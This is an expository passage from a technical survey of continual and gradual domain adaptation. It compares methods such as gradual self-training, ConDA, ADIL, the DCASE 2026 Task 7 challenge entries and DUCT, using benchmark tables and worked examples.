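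Their experiments tested whether gradual steps help real networks. In rotating MNIST, the source digits were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and the target digits by 55 to 60, with other images at angles in between. On Portraits, a set of American high-school photographs, a network learned to classify gender in pictures from 1905 to 1935, then adapted to pictures from 1969 to 1973. The table shows target accuracy in percent.

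| Training | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training directly on the target | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images together | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The intermediate images helped far more when used in order than when mixed together. The images themselves also had to change gradually. When Kumar and colleagues used only upright and strongly rotated digits, and slowly raised the share of rotated ones, accuracy was just 33.5 percent. Although the mixture changed little from one domain to the next, each newly rotated digit still went from upright to strongly rotated in one step.

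Regularisation, here meaning training techniques that favour a wide margin, also mattered. In the seat example, a boundary left at 1.5 fits the pseudo-labels as well as one at 1.8, but after the second step it misclassifies 10 percent of the chairs. In another comparison on rotating MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8 to 45.8 percent without regularisation. It also fell, to 44.1 percent, when hard labels were replaced with the network's own probabilities (soft labels), because a network trained to match its own probabilities has nothing to correct. CoTTA can use soft labels because they come from a different copy of the network.

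*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) tightened the bound under more general assumptions. With $\varepsilon_0$ for the source error and $\Delta$ for the average distance between neighbouring domains, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound is

$$\varepsilon_0+T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}$$

Each step now adds to the error instead of multiplying it. The term $T\Delta$ is the length of the whole path from source to target. Splitting the same path into more steps doesn't lengthen it, but each extra step adds sampling error. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) therefore derives a best number of steps. It also recommends placing the intermediate domains close to the shortest path when they can be chosen or generated. The new bound doesn't contradict the doubling example, where the shifts are presumably large enough to make $T\Delta$ uninformative.

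Some methods still do badly when the images change gradually. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues slowly raised each corruption to full strength and then lowered it again. Tent's average error was 30.7 percent, worse than the unadapted network's 24.8, whereas CoTTA's was 10.4. The gradual stream had nine stages per corruption instead of one, which gave errors more time to accumulate. Gradual self-training also differs from Tent because it finishes a regularised round of training on each domain before moving to the next. Its experiments are domain adaptation because performance is measured only on the final target, and the intermediate domains are steps towards that target.

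### A small store of target images

When images arrive in small batches, a network may overfit to the latest one. To prevent this, *ConDA*, a method from 2021 (not the similarly named *CONDA* of 2022), keeps a small store of target images, with an equal share for each predicted class, and mixes them into every new batch. Each time, it clusters the stored and new images together to assign new pseudo-labels, rather than reusing the stored images' earlier ones.

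The clustering starts from the head's predictions. The initial centre of class $k$ is an average of the features, weighted by the predicted probability of that class:

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i p_k(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)}{\sum_i p_k(x_i)}$$

Each image gets the label of the nearest centre. The method then recomputes the centres from these labels and assigns the images once more. Each cluster starts from a class that the head already knows, so its number has a fixed meaning, unlike the arbitrary numbers in the Split MNIST example. The output head stays frozen, so the features have to move towards the old decision boundaries. However, if the head consistently mistakes one class for another, the clusters can repeat the error.

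On Office-31, a network that adapted to the whole target at once averaged 92.4 percent accuracy. With batches of 62 images and no store, it averaged 88.9 percent. ConDA, with a store of 124 images, reached 90.7 percent, but part of this gain came from one of its losses, which pushes the network to predict all classes equally often. Without that loss, accuracy fell to 89.5 percent. The same loss would do harm in a stream where bicycles are three times as common as buses. On Office-Home, a store of eight images per class added only 0.7 points over no store, while increasing the batch size from 64 to 256 added 5.6.

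ConDA tests the final network on all the target images, including those from early batches. Because these images all come from the same domain, this is still domain adaptation with limited storage.

*Unsupervised Continual Learning for Gradually Varying Domains*, a follow-up by Taufique, Jahan and Savakis, allows only one pass over each batch. They found that dropping the oldest stored images first worked slightly better, because pseudo-labels are most reliable when the stored and new images are similar. This suits their evaluation, which counts only the final target. A domain-incremental learner needs to keep its oldest images, because they help prevent it from forgetting the oldest domains.

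### A set of prototypes for each domain

In *Unsupervised Continual Domain Shift Learning with Multi-Prototype Modeling* (2025), Sun, Zhang and colleagues start from a labelled source domain and adapt to several unlabelled target domains in turn. Their method also returns to earlier domains. They argue that a single classifier for all domains may be far from the best one for each, even when training has aligned the features. The method therefore gives each domain its own classifier, which compares an image's features with one prototype per class.

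When a domain arrives, a temporary copy of the model adapts to it and produces pseudo-labels. The method trains a new set of prototypes on these labels with the feature extractor frozen, then trains the whole model on new and stored images. To limit forgetting, it also distills from the previous model on the stored images. The store holds 200 items in total, including the prototypes.

Test images come without domain labels, so the method estimates each image's domain from features in the network's first block, which respond more to visual style than to content. If an image resembles photographs more than sketches, the photograph classifier gets more weight, but the others still contribute. With this soft routing, a wrong domain estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong prediction.

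Sun and colleagues measure accuracy on each target domain before training on it, just after adapting to it, and again after adapting to later domains. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of their method and CoDAG, an earlier method with a single classifier. Besides PACS and DomainNet, they use Digits-five, which contains digits from five sources.

| Test | PACS: CoDAG | PACS: new method | Digits-five: CoDAG | Digits-five: new method | DomainNet: CoDAG | DomainNet: new method |
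|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the domain | 72.2 | 74.2 | 77.4 | 79.3 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Just after adapting | 87.6 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 94.3 | 71.0 | 73.5 |
| After later domains | 88.8 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 |

The last row is the relevant one for domain-incremental learning. Some other methods score lower when retested on earlier targets. On Digits-five, SHOT+, a method designed for a single target, averaged 78.6 percent just after adapting to each target, but only 58.2 percent on earlier targets after adapting to later ones.

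Separate prototypes account for only part of the improvement over the single classifier, and routing accounts for a smaller part. When the classifiers were weighted equally, with no inference about the domain, the average over all three tests was 0.8 to 1.3 points above CoDAG's. Inferring the domain added another 0.2 to 0.7 points, and comparing test images directly with stored ones added 0.3 to 1.1. The single classifier was never much less accurate, even though it was trained on every target domain with pseudo-labels. One head kept most of its accuracy on old domains when training began with labelled data and used a small store of images and distillation from the previous model.

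## Sound classification: from European cities to the DCASE 2026 challenge

The single head in Sun and colleagues' comparison had access to a small store of old images. In *Domain-Incremental Learning for Audio Classification*, Mulimani and Mesaros (2024) trained sound classifiers with true labels in every domain but no old recordings. Their main task was acoustic scene classification, in which a network names the kind of place a recording comes from, such as a bus, a park or a metro station.

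### From six cities to Korea

The first domain combined recordings from Barcelona, Helsinki, London, Paris, Stockholm and Vienna. Lisbon, Lyon and Prague followed as separate domains, and Korea came last. The European recordings covered ten kinds of scene, but the Korean ones covered only four of them: bus, park, metro and metro station. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over all domains seen so far.

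| Method | After Prague | After Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Updating only the head | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.4 | 31.1 |
| Newest domain only, trained from scratch | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| Distillation of outputs | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Distillation of outputs and features | 41.4 | 35.6 |
| All domains trained together | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| Separate means and variances | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Separate heads | 57.4 | 59.6 |
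| Separate normalisation, one head | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Separate normalisation and heads | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| Complete method (ADIL) | 68.7 | 71.9 |

In this experiment, the systems were given the domain of each test recording. Only the last five methods could use this information, because they keep separate parts for each domain. The others use a single set of weights for all domains.

After fine-tuning, the network averaged 31.1 percent accuracy over the five domains, less than half the accuracy of joint training. A network trained from scratch on the Korean recordings alone averaged 34.1 percent, so whatever fine-tuning retained from Europe gave no measurable benefit. A network trained only on Korea can reach 86.0 percent there. If the fine-tuned network did equally well in Korea, it averaged only about 17 percent over the four European domains.

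The missing scenes explain part of this collapse. No Korean recording has any of the six missing labels, so training only lowers the scores of those six outputs, as it did for benches without pseudo-labels. If the ten scenes are equally common, a head that has stopped using those outputs can classify at most 40 percent of the European recordings correctly. The Korean dataset was also large. Mulimani and Mesaros's earlier paper, *Online Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Classify Acoustic Scenes in All Locations* (2024), lists 18,674 Korean training recordings and 6,122 from the six cities.

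But fine-tuning was already failing before Korea was added. It was 26 points behind joint training after Prague, when every domain so far had contained all ten scenes. Mulimani and Mesaros also ran the sequence with Korea first and only the four common scenes throughout. Fine-tuning then ended at 65.3 percent, joint training at 87.4 and their own method at 83.4.

Freezing the features didn't protect the old domains either. When training updated only the head, accuracy after Korea was 22.7 percent, even lower than with fine-tuning. With the same frozen features but a separate head for each domain, it was 59.6 percent. The 37-point difference shows how much accuracy can be lost by updating a shared head, even when nothing else in the network changes.

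Distilling the previous model's outputs on new recordings barely improved on fine-tuning. This fits the results of Learning without Forgetting on other benchmarks, where training the new model to match the old one's outputs on new data preserved performance on old domains only if the old and new domains were similar.

### Normalisation for each domain

Separate heads still left the network 12 points short of the complete method. Most of the rest came from batch normalisation, the layers that rescale a network's features. For a feature value $h$ in domain $d$, such a layer computes

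$$\bar h=\gamma_d\,\frac{h-\mu_d}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_d$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d^2$ are the feature's mean and variance, $\gamma_d$ and $\beta_d$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network has one set of these values for all data. In domain-specific batch normalisation, each domain has its own.

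Suppose one feature measures low rumble, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in Europe, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in Korea (the numbers are invented). A Korean recording with the value 5 is average for Korea. Normalizing it with the European statistics gives 3, so the later layers would treat it as extremely loud. Normalizing it with the Korean statistics gives 0, the value those layers normally receive for an average recording.

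In their earlier paper, Mulimani and Mesaros replaced only the means and variances, using ten unlabelled recordings from each new European city and eight from Korea. This raised accuracy over the unadapted network by 8.9 points in Prague and 9.7 in Korea. In the later comparison, this approach finished at 52.2 percent. Also learning the scale and shift from labelled recordings raised accuracy to 67.9 percent, the same as joint training.

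That version had only one output head, which was trained on the six cities and then frozen. A single head can therefore work for five domains after training on only one of them, if the layers below it produce features in the form it was trained on. Also giving each domain its own head added only 1.5 points.

The complete method, ADIL, adds the scores of each new head to those of the first one:

$$z=G_1(\phi_d(x))+G_d(\phi_d(x))$$

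Here $\phi_d(x)$ stands for the features with domain $d$'s normalisation, $G_1$ is the first head and $G_d$ is the new one. The new head only has to correct the first, and this gained another 2.5 points. Training on a new domain changes only that domain's normalisation and head. The convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, stay as they were after training on the six cities. ADIL's four-point lead over joint training depends on the domain's identity, which the jointly trained network did not have.

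The idea of separate normalisation comes from domain adaptation. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) reports that a linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which of two image collections a batch came from, using only the means and variances in the batch normalisation layers. The paper concludes that adapting the output layer alone is not enough, which is consistent with the poor result of the head-only version in Europe and Korea.

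In *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Chang, You and colleagues (2019) gave a labelled source and an unlabelled target separate normalisation values and shared all other weights. An existing adaptation method supplied the first pseudo-labels for the target. The network then trained on both domains, and its own predictions gradually replaced those pseudo-labels. At test time, the network always uses the target's values, but with a sequence of domains, the system has to choose which set of values to use for each recording.

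### Choosing the most certain answer

When the domain is unknown, ADIL runs each recording through every branch, meaning the shared layers combined with one domain's normalisation and head. It then keeps the answer from the branch with the lowest entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Tent minimises. The reasoning is that a branch should be more certain about recordings like those it trained on. In an invented example, two recordings from the Korean metro go through a European and a Korean branch:

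| Recording | Branch | Bus | Metro | Park | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | European | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| First | Korean | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Second | European | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Second | Korean | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

For the first recording, the Korean branch has the lower entropy, and the system correctly answers "metro". For the second, the Korean branch is right again, but the European branch is very confident in a wrong answer, so the system chooses the European branch and answers "bus".

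Confident mistakes like this are common in neural networks. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from a standard type of unit are almost always highly confident about inputs far from anything they trained on. A recording very unlike the training data may therefore produce low entropy, just as a familiar one may.

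The rule predates its use in sound classification. *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (2019) proposes using it to choose between tasks, but warns that it depends on recognising unfamiliar inputs, which was far from solved. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses the same principle to choose between stored masks, each of which switches on a different part of a network. Because testing every mask takes one pass through the network per task, the paper also develops a faster search.

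One remedy is to test whether a branch remains confident when the input changes slightly. *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) averages each branch's predictions over several altered copies of an image before computing the entropy. Suppose the European branch gives "bus" a probability of 0.95 for one copy of the second recording and "park" 0.95 for another. The average is split between the two, and its entropy is 0.83. If the Korean branch gives both copies the same probabilities as before, its entropy is still 0.80, so the system now correctly chooses the Korean branch. This doesn't help if the wrong branch makes the same confident mistake on every copy.

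After training on Korea, ADIL's accuracy was 71.9 percent when the domain was known and 53.0 percent when it wasn't. In the order that began with Korea, it fell from 83.4 to 73.7 percent. Both results without knowledge of the domain were well above ordinary fine-tuning but well below joint training. The larger drop may partly reflect the number of scenes. The entropy of a prediction over four scenes can't exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39, while over ten scenes it can reach $\ln 10$, or 2.30. That would favour the Korean branch even for European recordings. The order that began with Korea would not have this bias, because every branch had four scenes.

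Mulimani and Mesaros also ran tests on recordings that can contain several sounds at once. They used AudioSet, which comes from YouTube, and FSD50K, which comes from the sound-sharing site Freesound. The table shows the final average of a score out of 100. The score is highest when a system ranks the sounds that are present above all the others.

| Method | AudioSet, then FSD50K | FSD50K, then AudioSet |
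|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 45.8 | 26.4 |
| ADIL, domain known | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| ADIL, domain inferred | 32.0 | 29.4 |

In the first order, separate parts beat fine-tuning by less than two points when the domain was known, but lost to it by almost 14 when it wasn't. The separate parts prevented overwriting, so the AudioSet branch kept exactly what it had learned. But accuracy on old recordings could still fall, because every new branch is another the system may choose by mistake.

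### Three domains and no labels for them

Task 7 of the DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) 2026 challenge was a competition on this problem. Entrants had to build a system that learns ten sounds in three domains, called D1, D2 and D3. The sounds are alarms, crying babies, barking, engines, fire, footsteps, knocking, ringing telephones, pianos and speech.

Only the organisers had D1 recordings for training. Participants received a network already trained on D1, then 139 minutes of labelled audio from D2 and 275 from D3. They could not use the D2 audio when training on D3. DCASE's *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Audio Classification*, the official description, also prohibits outside data and pretrained models. The final test mixed recordings from all three domains without domain labels, and systems had to classify each recording independently. The score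 is calculated by averaging accuracy over the classes in each domain, then averaging the three results with equal weight.

According to DCASE's published results, 20 of the 21 teams beat the organisers' baseline. The table shows the scores, in percent, of the best system from each of the top four teams.

| System | D1 | D2 | D3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GIST and Hanwha Vision | 87.07 | 81.45 | 70.34 | 79.62 |
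| 2. Chosun University | 91.71 | 79.74 | 62.42 | 77.96 |
| 3. Soongsil University | 88.82 | 78.62 | 63.32 | 76.92 |
| 4. University of Surrey | 80.25 | 82.63 | 62.49 | 75.12 |
| Baseline | 89.15 | 49.72 | 42.18 | 60.35 |

Like ADIL, the baseline uses separate normalisation for each domain and chooses the branch with the lowest entropy. It beat the winner on D1 by two points but was about 32 points behind on D2 and 28 on D3. Poor routing partly explains its strong result on D1, because a system that chooses the D1 branch too often rarely misroutes D1 recordings.

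Casciotti and colleagues, who organised the task, measured how much this bias lowered accuracy during development, when labelled test recordings existed only for D2 and D3. The baseline averaged 63.8 percent when given the correct domain and 52.5 percent when it had to choose the branch itself. Accuracy fell from 70.6 to 59.0 percent on D2 and from 56.9 to 46.1 percent on D3. The system often chose the D1 branch for D2 and D3 recordings, probably because the shared layers had been trained only on D1.

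### Two systems that avoid the choice

The winning system, described by Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) in *Domain-incremental audio classification using domain-specific experts and prototype classifier*, never chooses a domain. It uses stacks of five networks, called experts. The first is the original D1 network. The second is trained on D2 starting from the first's weights, and the third on D3 starting from the second's. The other two are trained from scratch, one on D2 and one on D3. Each expert stays fixed after its training, so training on later domains can't overwrite it.

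A recording passes through all five experts, and each produces 2,048 features. The system scales each expert's features to the same length, so that none dominates because its numbers are larger, then joins them into one list of 10,240 numbers. A single output head compares this list with a learned prototype for each class. Like Chen and colleagues' re-identification method, it divides the similarities by a small number $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities, which magnifies small differences. If two classes have similarities of 0.60 and 0.58, the first is only 1.2 times as probable as the second when $\tau$ is 0.1, its starting value. When $\tau$ is 0.006, within the range that training settled on, the first is 28 times as probable.

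Park and colleagues train the head after all the experts are complete, on stored features from D2 and D3 together. This avoids training on one domain after another, which ruined the shared head in Korea. However, the D2 audio is no longer available by the time the two D3 experts exist, so those experts can't extract features from it. Park and colleagues estimate the missing features with a small network that predicts the last two experts' features from those of the first three. The network learns this relationship from D3 recordings, which can pass through all five experts, and then applies it to D2. The method assumes that the relationship is similar in both domains.

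Some of the experts also train on artificial examples of earlier domains. The team starts with a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's frequencies over time) of random noise and adjusts it until an earlier expert assigns it to a chosen class and its features match the averages stored in that expert's normalisation layers. Each training batch mixes these examples with real recordings.

The choice of experts mattered more than the artificial examples or the predicted features. Without the two networks trained from scratch, accuracy on the development data dropped to 63.5 percent. The team submitted three individual stacks, which scored between 78.00 and 78.78 percent in the final test, and combining them gave 79.62 percent. The head reached 87 percent on D1 without training on any recordings from it, presumably because the first expert's features still worked well and the classes were similar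 enough across domains.

This method needs stored features from every old training recording, which may raise the same confidentiality problem as ReCL's reconstructed examples. A team that finished eleventh interpreted the challenge's rules more strictly than the winners did and stored only averages and variances.

The runner-up also sends every recording down the same path, but through a single combined network. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OR-KDL*, freeze the D1 network and learn low-rank corrections to its weights, as MILE does for street scenes. MILE selects one domain's corrections for each image, whereas this system adds them all up:

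$$W=W_1+\Delta W_2+\Delta W_3$$

Because the corrections for D3 change the answers on D2 as well, the team needs two further protections. Training on each new domain includes distillation from the previous model. It also removes the part of each gradient $G$ that points in directions the earlier weights already use:

$$G'=G-G\,QQ^{\top}$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that the team computes from the earlier weights and corrections, without old recordings. For example, if the earlier weights used only the first of two directions, a gradient of $(3,4)$ would become $(0,4)$, and training could change the weights only along the second direction.

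These protections reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. In development, learning D3 lowered the main version's accuracy on D2 from 83.8 to 79.7 percent. Another version, which used a simpler form of correction and less artificial variation in the training recordings of two delicate classes, lost only 1.9 points on D2. It was no better overall, because it started lower on D2 and did slightly worse on D3. The submitted system averages the predictions of 20 such models, and its accuracy of 91.71 percent on D1 was the highest in the challenge. Adding corrections to a fixed network evidently did little harm to accuracy on D1, whose recordings the team never had.

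### Blending the branches

The third-placed team kept a separate branch for each domain but let all of them contribute. *DIRNET* (Choi, Kim and Im, 2026) weights the D2 and D3 branches by how close a recording's features are to that domain's prototype of each class. The D1 branch gets a fixed score, 0.70 in the team's best system, because they had no D1 recordings from which to compute prototypes.

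Suppose a recording scores 0.90 for D2 and 0.30 for D3, while D1's score is 0.70. Dividing each score by the total of 1.90 gives weights of 0.37 for D1, 0.47 for D2 and 0.16 for D3. If a recording is far from both sets of prototypes, with scores of 0.20 for D2 and 0.10 for D3, D1's weight rises to 0.70. The system therefore treats a recording that resembles neither D2 nor D3 as probably coming from D1. This assumption would fail for recordings from a fourth, unfamiliar domain. The system also increases the contrast between the weights for D2 and D3 when their distances are close.

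In other versions, Choi and colleagues calculated the weights from measures of each branch's confidence, including entropy. The better of these versions averaged 72.25 percent in the final test, compared with 76.92 percent for the version with prototypes. On D3, the difference was about 12 points. The versions also differed in their training, so the prototypes may not explain the whole difference.

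Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who came fourth, found in *A Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Audio Classification System* that the baseline's entropy rule sent only 16 percent of D3 recordings to the D3 branch, because the D1 branch was systematically overconfident. Their simplest system corrects this by dividing the D1 branch's class scores by 8 before computing probabilities. In the metro example, the same correction to the European branch would raise its entropy on the second recording from 0.22 to 1.07, and the system would choose the Korean branch.

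The correction also gives a high entropy to D1 recordings on which the D1 branch is rightly confident, so it may wrongly send them to another branch. Because the development data contained no labelled D1 recordings, the team couldn't measure how often this happens.

Their main system instead uses a small learned router, which estimates whether a recording comes from D2 or D3 and blends those two branches accordingly. The router takes its input features from the original D1 network. Features from the adapted branches worked worse, apparently because those branches had partly memorised their own training recordings and so behaved differently on new ones. The router can't select the D1 branch. The system had the highest D2 score in the final test, but its D1 score was nearly nine points below the baseline. It still classified 80 percent of D1 recordings correctly without that branch.

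The system's average score on D2 and D3 also fell from 77.5 percent in development to 72.6 percent in the final test. That is a drop of five points, compared with three for the winner and two for the runner-up. The Surrey team had chosen which models to combine by searching for the best score on the development test recordings, so some of its development score was probably due to chance. The runner-up had made the same kind of choice using separate validation data.

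### How much better routing would help

Chang, Cheng and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was routing rather than the quality of the branches. The fifth-placed team, Divakar, Bajwa and Joshi, blamed the limited capacity of each branch, according to the summary on DCASE's results page. They added layers to each branch, more for the difficult D3 than for D2, and raised accuracy on the development data from 52.5 to 68.5 percent.

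The results suggest that the best systems needed better features as well as better ways to choose or combine them. Perfect routing would have raised the baseline by 11.3 points to 63.8 percent, still below the result that Divakar's team achieved without knowing the domain. The simplest Surrey system, with a single set of stronger branches, reached 70.8 percent.

*Evidence-Guided Expert Expansion for Domain-Agnostic Incremental Audio Classification* (Zhang, Cai and Li, 2026), the report from the eleventh-placed team, separates the two effects most clearly. The team's router combines several signals, including distance to prototypes, entropy and how well a recording matches each branch's normalisation. The table compares two versions of the router with a test in which the team forced the system to use the correct branch.

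| Development result, in percent | First router | Improved router | Correct branch forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 recordings sent to the D3 branch | 29.0 | 36.9 | 0 |
| D3 recordings sent to the D2 branch | 24.7 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Accuracy on D2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| Accuracy on D3 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 63.6 |

The improved router sent more D3 recordings to the right branch, but also more D2 recordings to the wrong one. Average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. More than a third of D2 recordings went to the D3 branch, but that branch often classified them correctly, so accuracy on D2 was only 4.8 points lower than when every recording went to the correct branch.

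Zhang and colleagues also call routing the dominant bottleneck, but perfect routing would have raised their system's average score by only three points, to 69.6 percent. The winning system scored 78.9 percent on the same development data without being given the domain. Once a router is reasonably good, improving the branches can therefore help more than improving the router further.

Routing accuracy can even be a misleading goal. In another test, the team used a stricter router that sent only 9.7 percent of D3 recordings to the D2 branch, but accuracy on D2 fell to 68.1 percent. They recommend reporting how often recordings from each domain reach each branch, along with accuracy both when the correct branch is forced and when the system chooses the branch.

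## Pretrained image and language models: learning new domains on a strong base

The DCASE challenge prohibited outside pretrained models, but most image and language systems now start from one. A network trained on millions of varied images produces useful features for many domains before it trains on the first domain in a sequence. It might therefore need to change so little that forgetting stops being a problem.

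Zhou, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Dual Consolidation for Pre-Trained Model-Based Domain-Incremental Learning* (2024), using a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on each of four benchmarks one domain at a time, repeating the training with five different domain orders. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs and rough QuickDraw doodles. CDDB-Hard has images from five sources, and the task is to tell real photographs from computer-generated ones. The table shows final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five orders.

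| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet | CORe50 | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.2 ± 1.4 | 28.2 ± 6.5 | 76.2 ± 2.4 | 50.1 ± 1.6 |
| Frozen network, class averages | 75.7 | 44.1 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| Replay, ten images per class | 83.8 ± 0.7 | 61.2 ± 1.2 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 63.2 ± 11.6 |
| DUCT | 86.9 ± 0.1 | 67.0 ± 1.4 | 94.5 ± 0.3 | 85.1 ± 0.5 |
| All domains trained together | 87.9 | 76.3 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

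Pretraining did not prevent forgetting. On DomainNet, fine-tuning finished 16 points below a frozen network that compares each image's features with the average for each class. Fine-tuning's final accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 35.8 percent, depending on the order of the domains. (The paper's summary table gives 38.8 percent, but it swaps the final accuracy with the average over all stages.) On Office-Home, whose images of everyday objects are closer to ImageNet's photographs, fine-tuning did about as well as the frozen network.

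Fine-tuning ended at the level of guessing on CDDB-Hard, but forgetting can't be the whole reason. Its accuracy averaged only 52.1 percent over all five stages, including the first, when there was nothing to forget. A network that classified 90 percent of images correctly after its first domain and guessed from then on would have averaged 58 percent. The CORe50 scores measure how well the network classifies images from unfamiliar settings, rather than measuring forgetting directly, because it was trained on eight indoor settings and tested only on three outdoor ones.

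### Merging features and realigning the classifier

Zhou and colleagues argue that training on one domain after another overwrites both the features and the classifier. Their method, DUCT, repairs them in separate steps.

For each domain $k$, DUCT fine-tunes the pretrained network and records how far every weight has moved from its pretrained value $\theta_0$. It then adds a share of these changes to the pretrained weights:

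$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\alpha\sum_{k}s_k\left(\theta_k-\theta_0\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $s_k$ measures how similar the class averages of domain $k$ are before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, and fine-tuning from there takes it to 1.4 on photographs and 0.8 on sketches. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.5, the merged value is 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.10) = 1.13. DUCT can add each new change to a running total and discard the fine-tuned copy, so it needs only one network at test time.

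Merging changes the features, so the old classifier no longer fits them. DUCT's classifier is a single layer, but it has a separate weight vector for each class in each domain, such as one for lions in photographs and another for lions in clip art. An image gets the class of the highest-scoring vector across all domains, so the system doesn't have to choose a domain first.

For the newest domain, DUCT retrains the vectors on the merged features. It has no images left from older domains, so it corrects their vectors by borrowing from the new ones:

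$$W_{\text{old}}'=(1-\beta)\,W_{\text{old}}+\beta\,W_{\text{new}}\,T$$

With $\beta$ at 0.5, half of each corrected vector is the old one and half is borrowed. The matrix $T$ sets how much each new class contributes to each old class. DUCT finds it by optimal transport, a way of matching two sets at the lowest total cost. The cost of matching two classes is the squared distance between their average features in the original pretrained network:

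$$\min_T\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\left\|c_i-c_j\right\|^2$$

with equal totals for every class on each side. Lions in clip art normally lie closer to photographed lions than to photographed teapots, so the correction for the photographed lion comes mainly from the retrained clip-art lion.

On CDDB-Hard, Zhou and colleagues added the steps one at a time. The frozen network scored 63.4 percent. Merging raised this to 74.2, or 76.8 with the similarity weights. Retraining the new classifier vectors raised it to 80.3, and correcting the old ones raised it to 82.4. Most of the gain came from the merged features, but the score would have been about 5.5 points lower with a classifier that didn't fit them.

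DUCT may be less reliable than these results suggest. When Kong and colleagues reran it on DomainNet, it reached 66.4 percent, close to the original result. On CDDB-Hard, they report only 71.2 percent, against 84.3 in the original study with the same domain order, and 39.0 points of forgetting. However, the 71.2 percent accuracy is inconsistent with that much forgetting. If accuracy on the first four domains fell by an average of 39 points, their final average can't exceed 61 percent, and even a perfect score on the fifth would bring the overall average to only 68.8. The rerun suggests a weakness on CDDB-Hard, but its size is uncertain.

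### Frozen networks with one head or several

Other methods freeze the pretrained network and train only small additions. The network's features can't change, but the additions can still forget earlier domains. *Inherited Adapter Experts for Replay-Free Domain-Incremental Learning* (Oh, Kong and Shin, 2026) compares thirteen such methods, including its own, on the same frozen transformer. Six train one shared set of additions and one head on every domain in turn, while seven keep some parts separate for each domain. The table gives the range of final accuracies in each group.

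| Additions to the frozen network | DomainNet | Office-Home | CDDB-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set and one head | 47.6–50.6 | 85.8–87.0 | 71.5–76.1 |
| Separate parts for each domain | 58.9–69.9 | 85.1–88.6 | 67.1–92.9 |
| One linear head, all domains trained together | 64.1 | 87.0 | 80.6 |

On Office-Home, sharing a head made little difference. On DomainNet, every method with a shared head finished at least eight points below every method with separate parts. The shared-head methods had learned the domains well enough. CODA-Prompt, one of the best, averaged 71.3 percent just after learning each domain but only 50.6 percent at the end.

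In the last row, a single linear head on the same frozen features reached 64.1 percent on DomainNet when it trained on all six domains together. One head can therefore classify images from all six domains much better than the shared methods did, and most of their lost accuracy came from learning the domains in sequence.

The separate parts need a router, but a simple one was enough. Oh and colleagues sent each image to the parts for the domain with the nearest average features, after allowing for how the features vary. On DomainNet, this sent 11.9 percent of images to the wrong domain's parts but lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points, because the wrong parts often recognised the object anyway.

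They also initialized each new domain's parts from the previous domain's. On CDDB-Hard, this raised accuracy from 59.4 to 82.1 percent when later domains' parts classified images from earlier domains. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 points because the router rarely sent earlier domains' images to later parts, but with a much weaker router it rose by 4.4 points.

### Class names as fixed reference points

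Using separate parts for each domain prevents forgetting, but makes it hard to share what was learned between domains. *Language as an Anchor* tries to connect the parts through the class names. The word "bus" means the same whether the picture is a sketch or a photograph, so its relation to other words can serve as a fixed reference. The method, LAVA, takes these relations from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text.

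CLIP's text network turns the name of each class $c$ into a vector $t_c$. LAVA describes class $y$ by its similarity to all $C$ names:

$$r_y=\left[\cos(t_y,t_1),\ldots,\cos(t_y,t_C)\right]$$

In each domain $d$, it also learns one visual anchor $a_c^d$ per class, and describes an image with features $g$ in the same way:

$$r_g=\left[\cos(g,a_1^d),\ldots,\cos(g,a_C^d)\right]$$

Training turns both lists into probabilities and adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them to the usual loss. If "car" has a similarity of 0.8 to "bus" and 0.5 to "bicycle", the features of a car should be more similar to the bus anchor than to the bicycle anchor in every domain. Cars in sketches and photographs can still have very different features, as long as the pattern of similarities is the same.

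LAVA uses these patterns to add information about similar classes in earlier domains to an image's features, then passes the result to a domain-specific classifier. Each domain also has its own anchors and its own learned inputs to the frozen image network, and all of these stay fixed after training. At test time, LAVA chooses a domain using each domain's average features, as MILE does.

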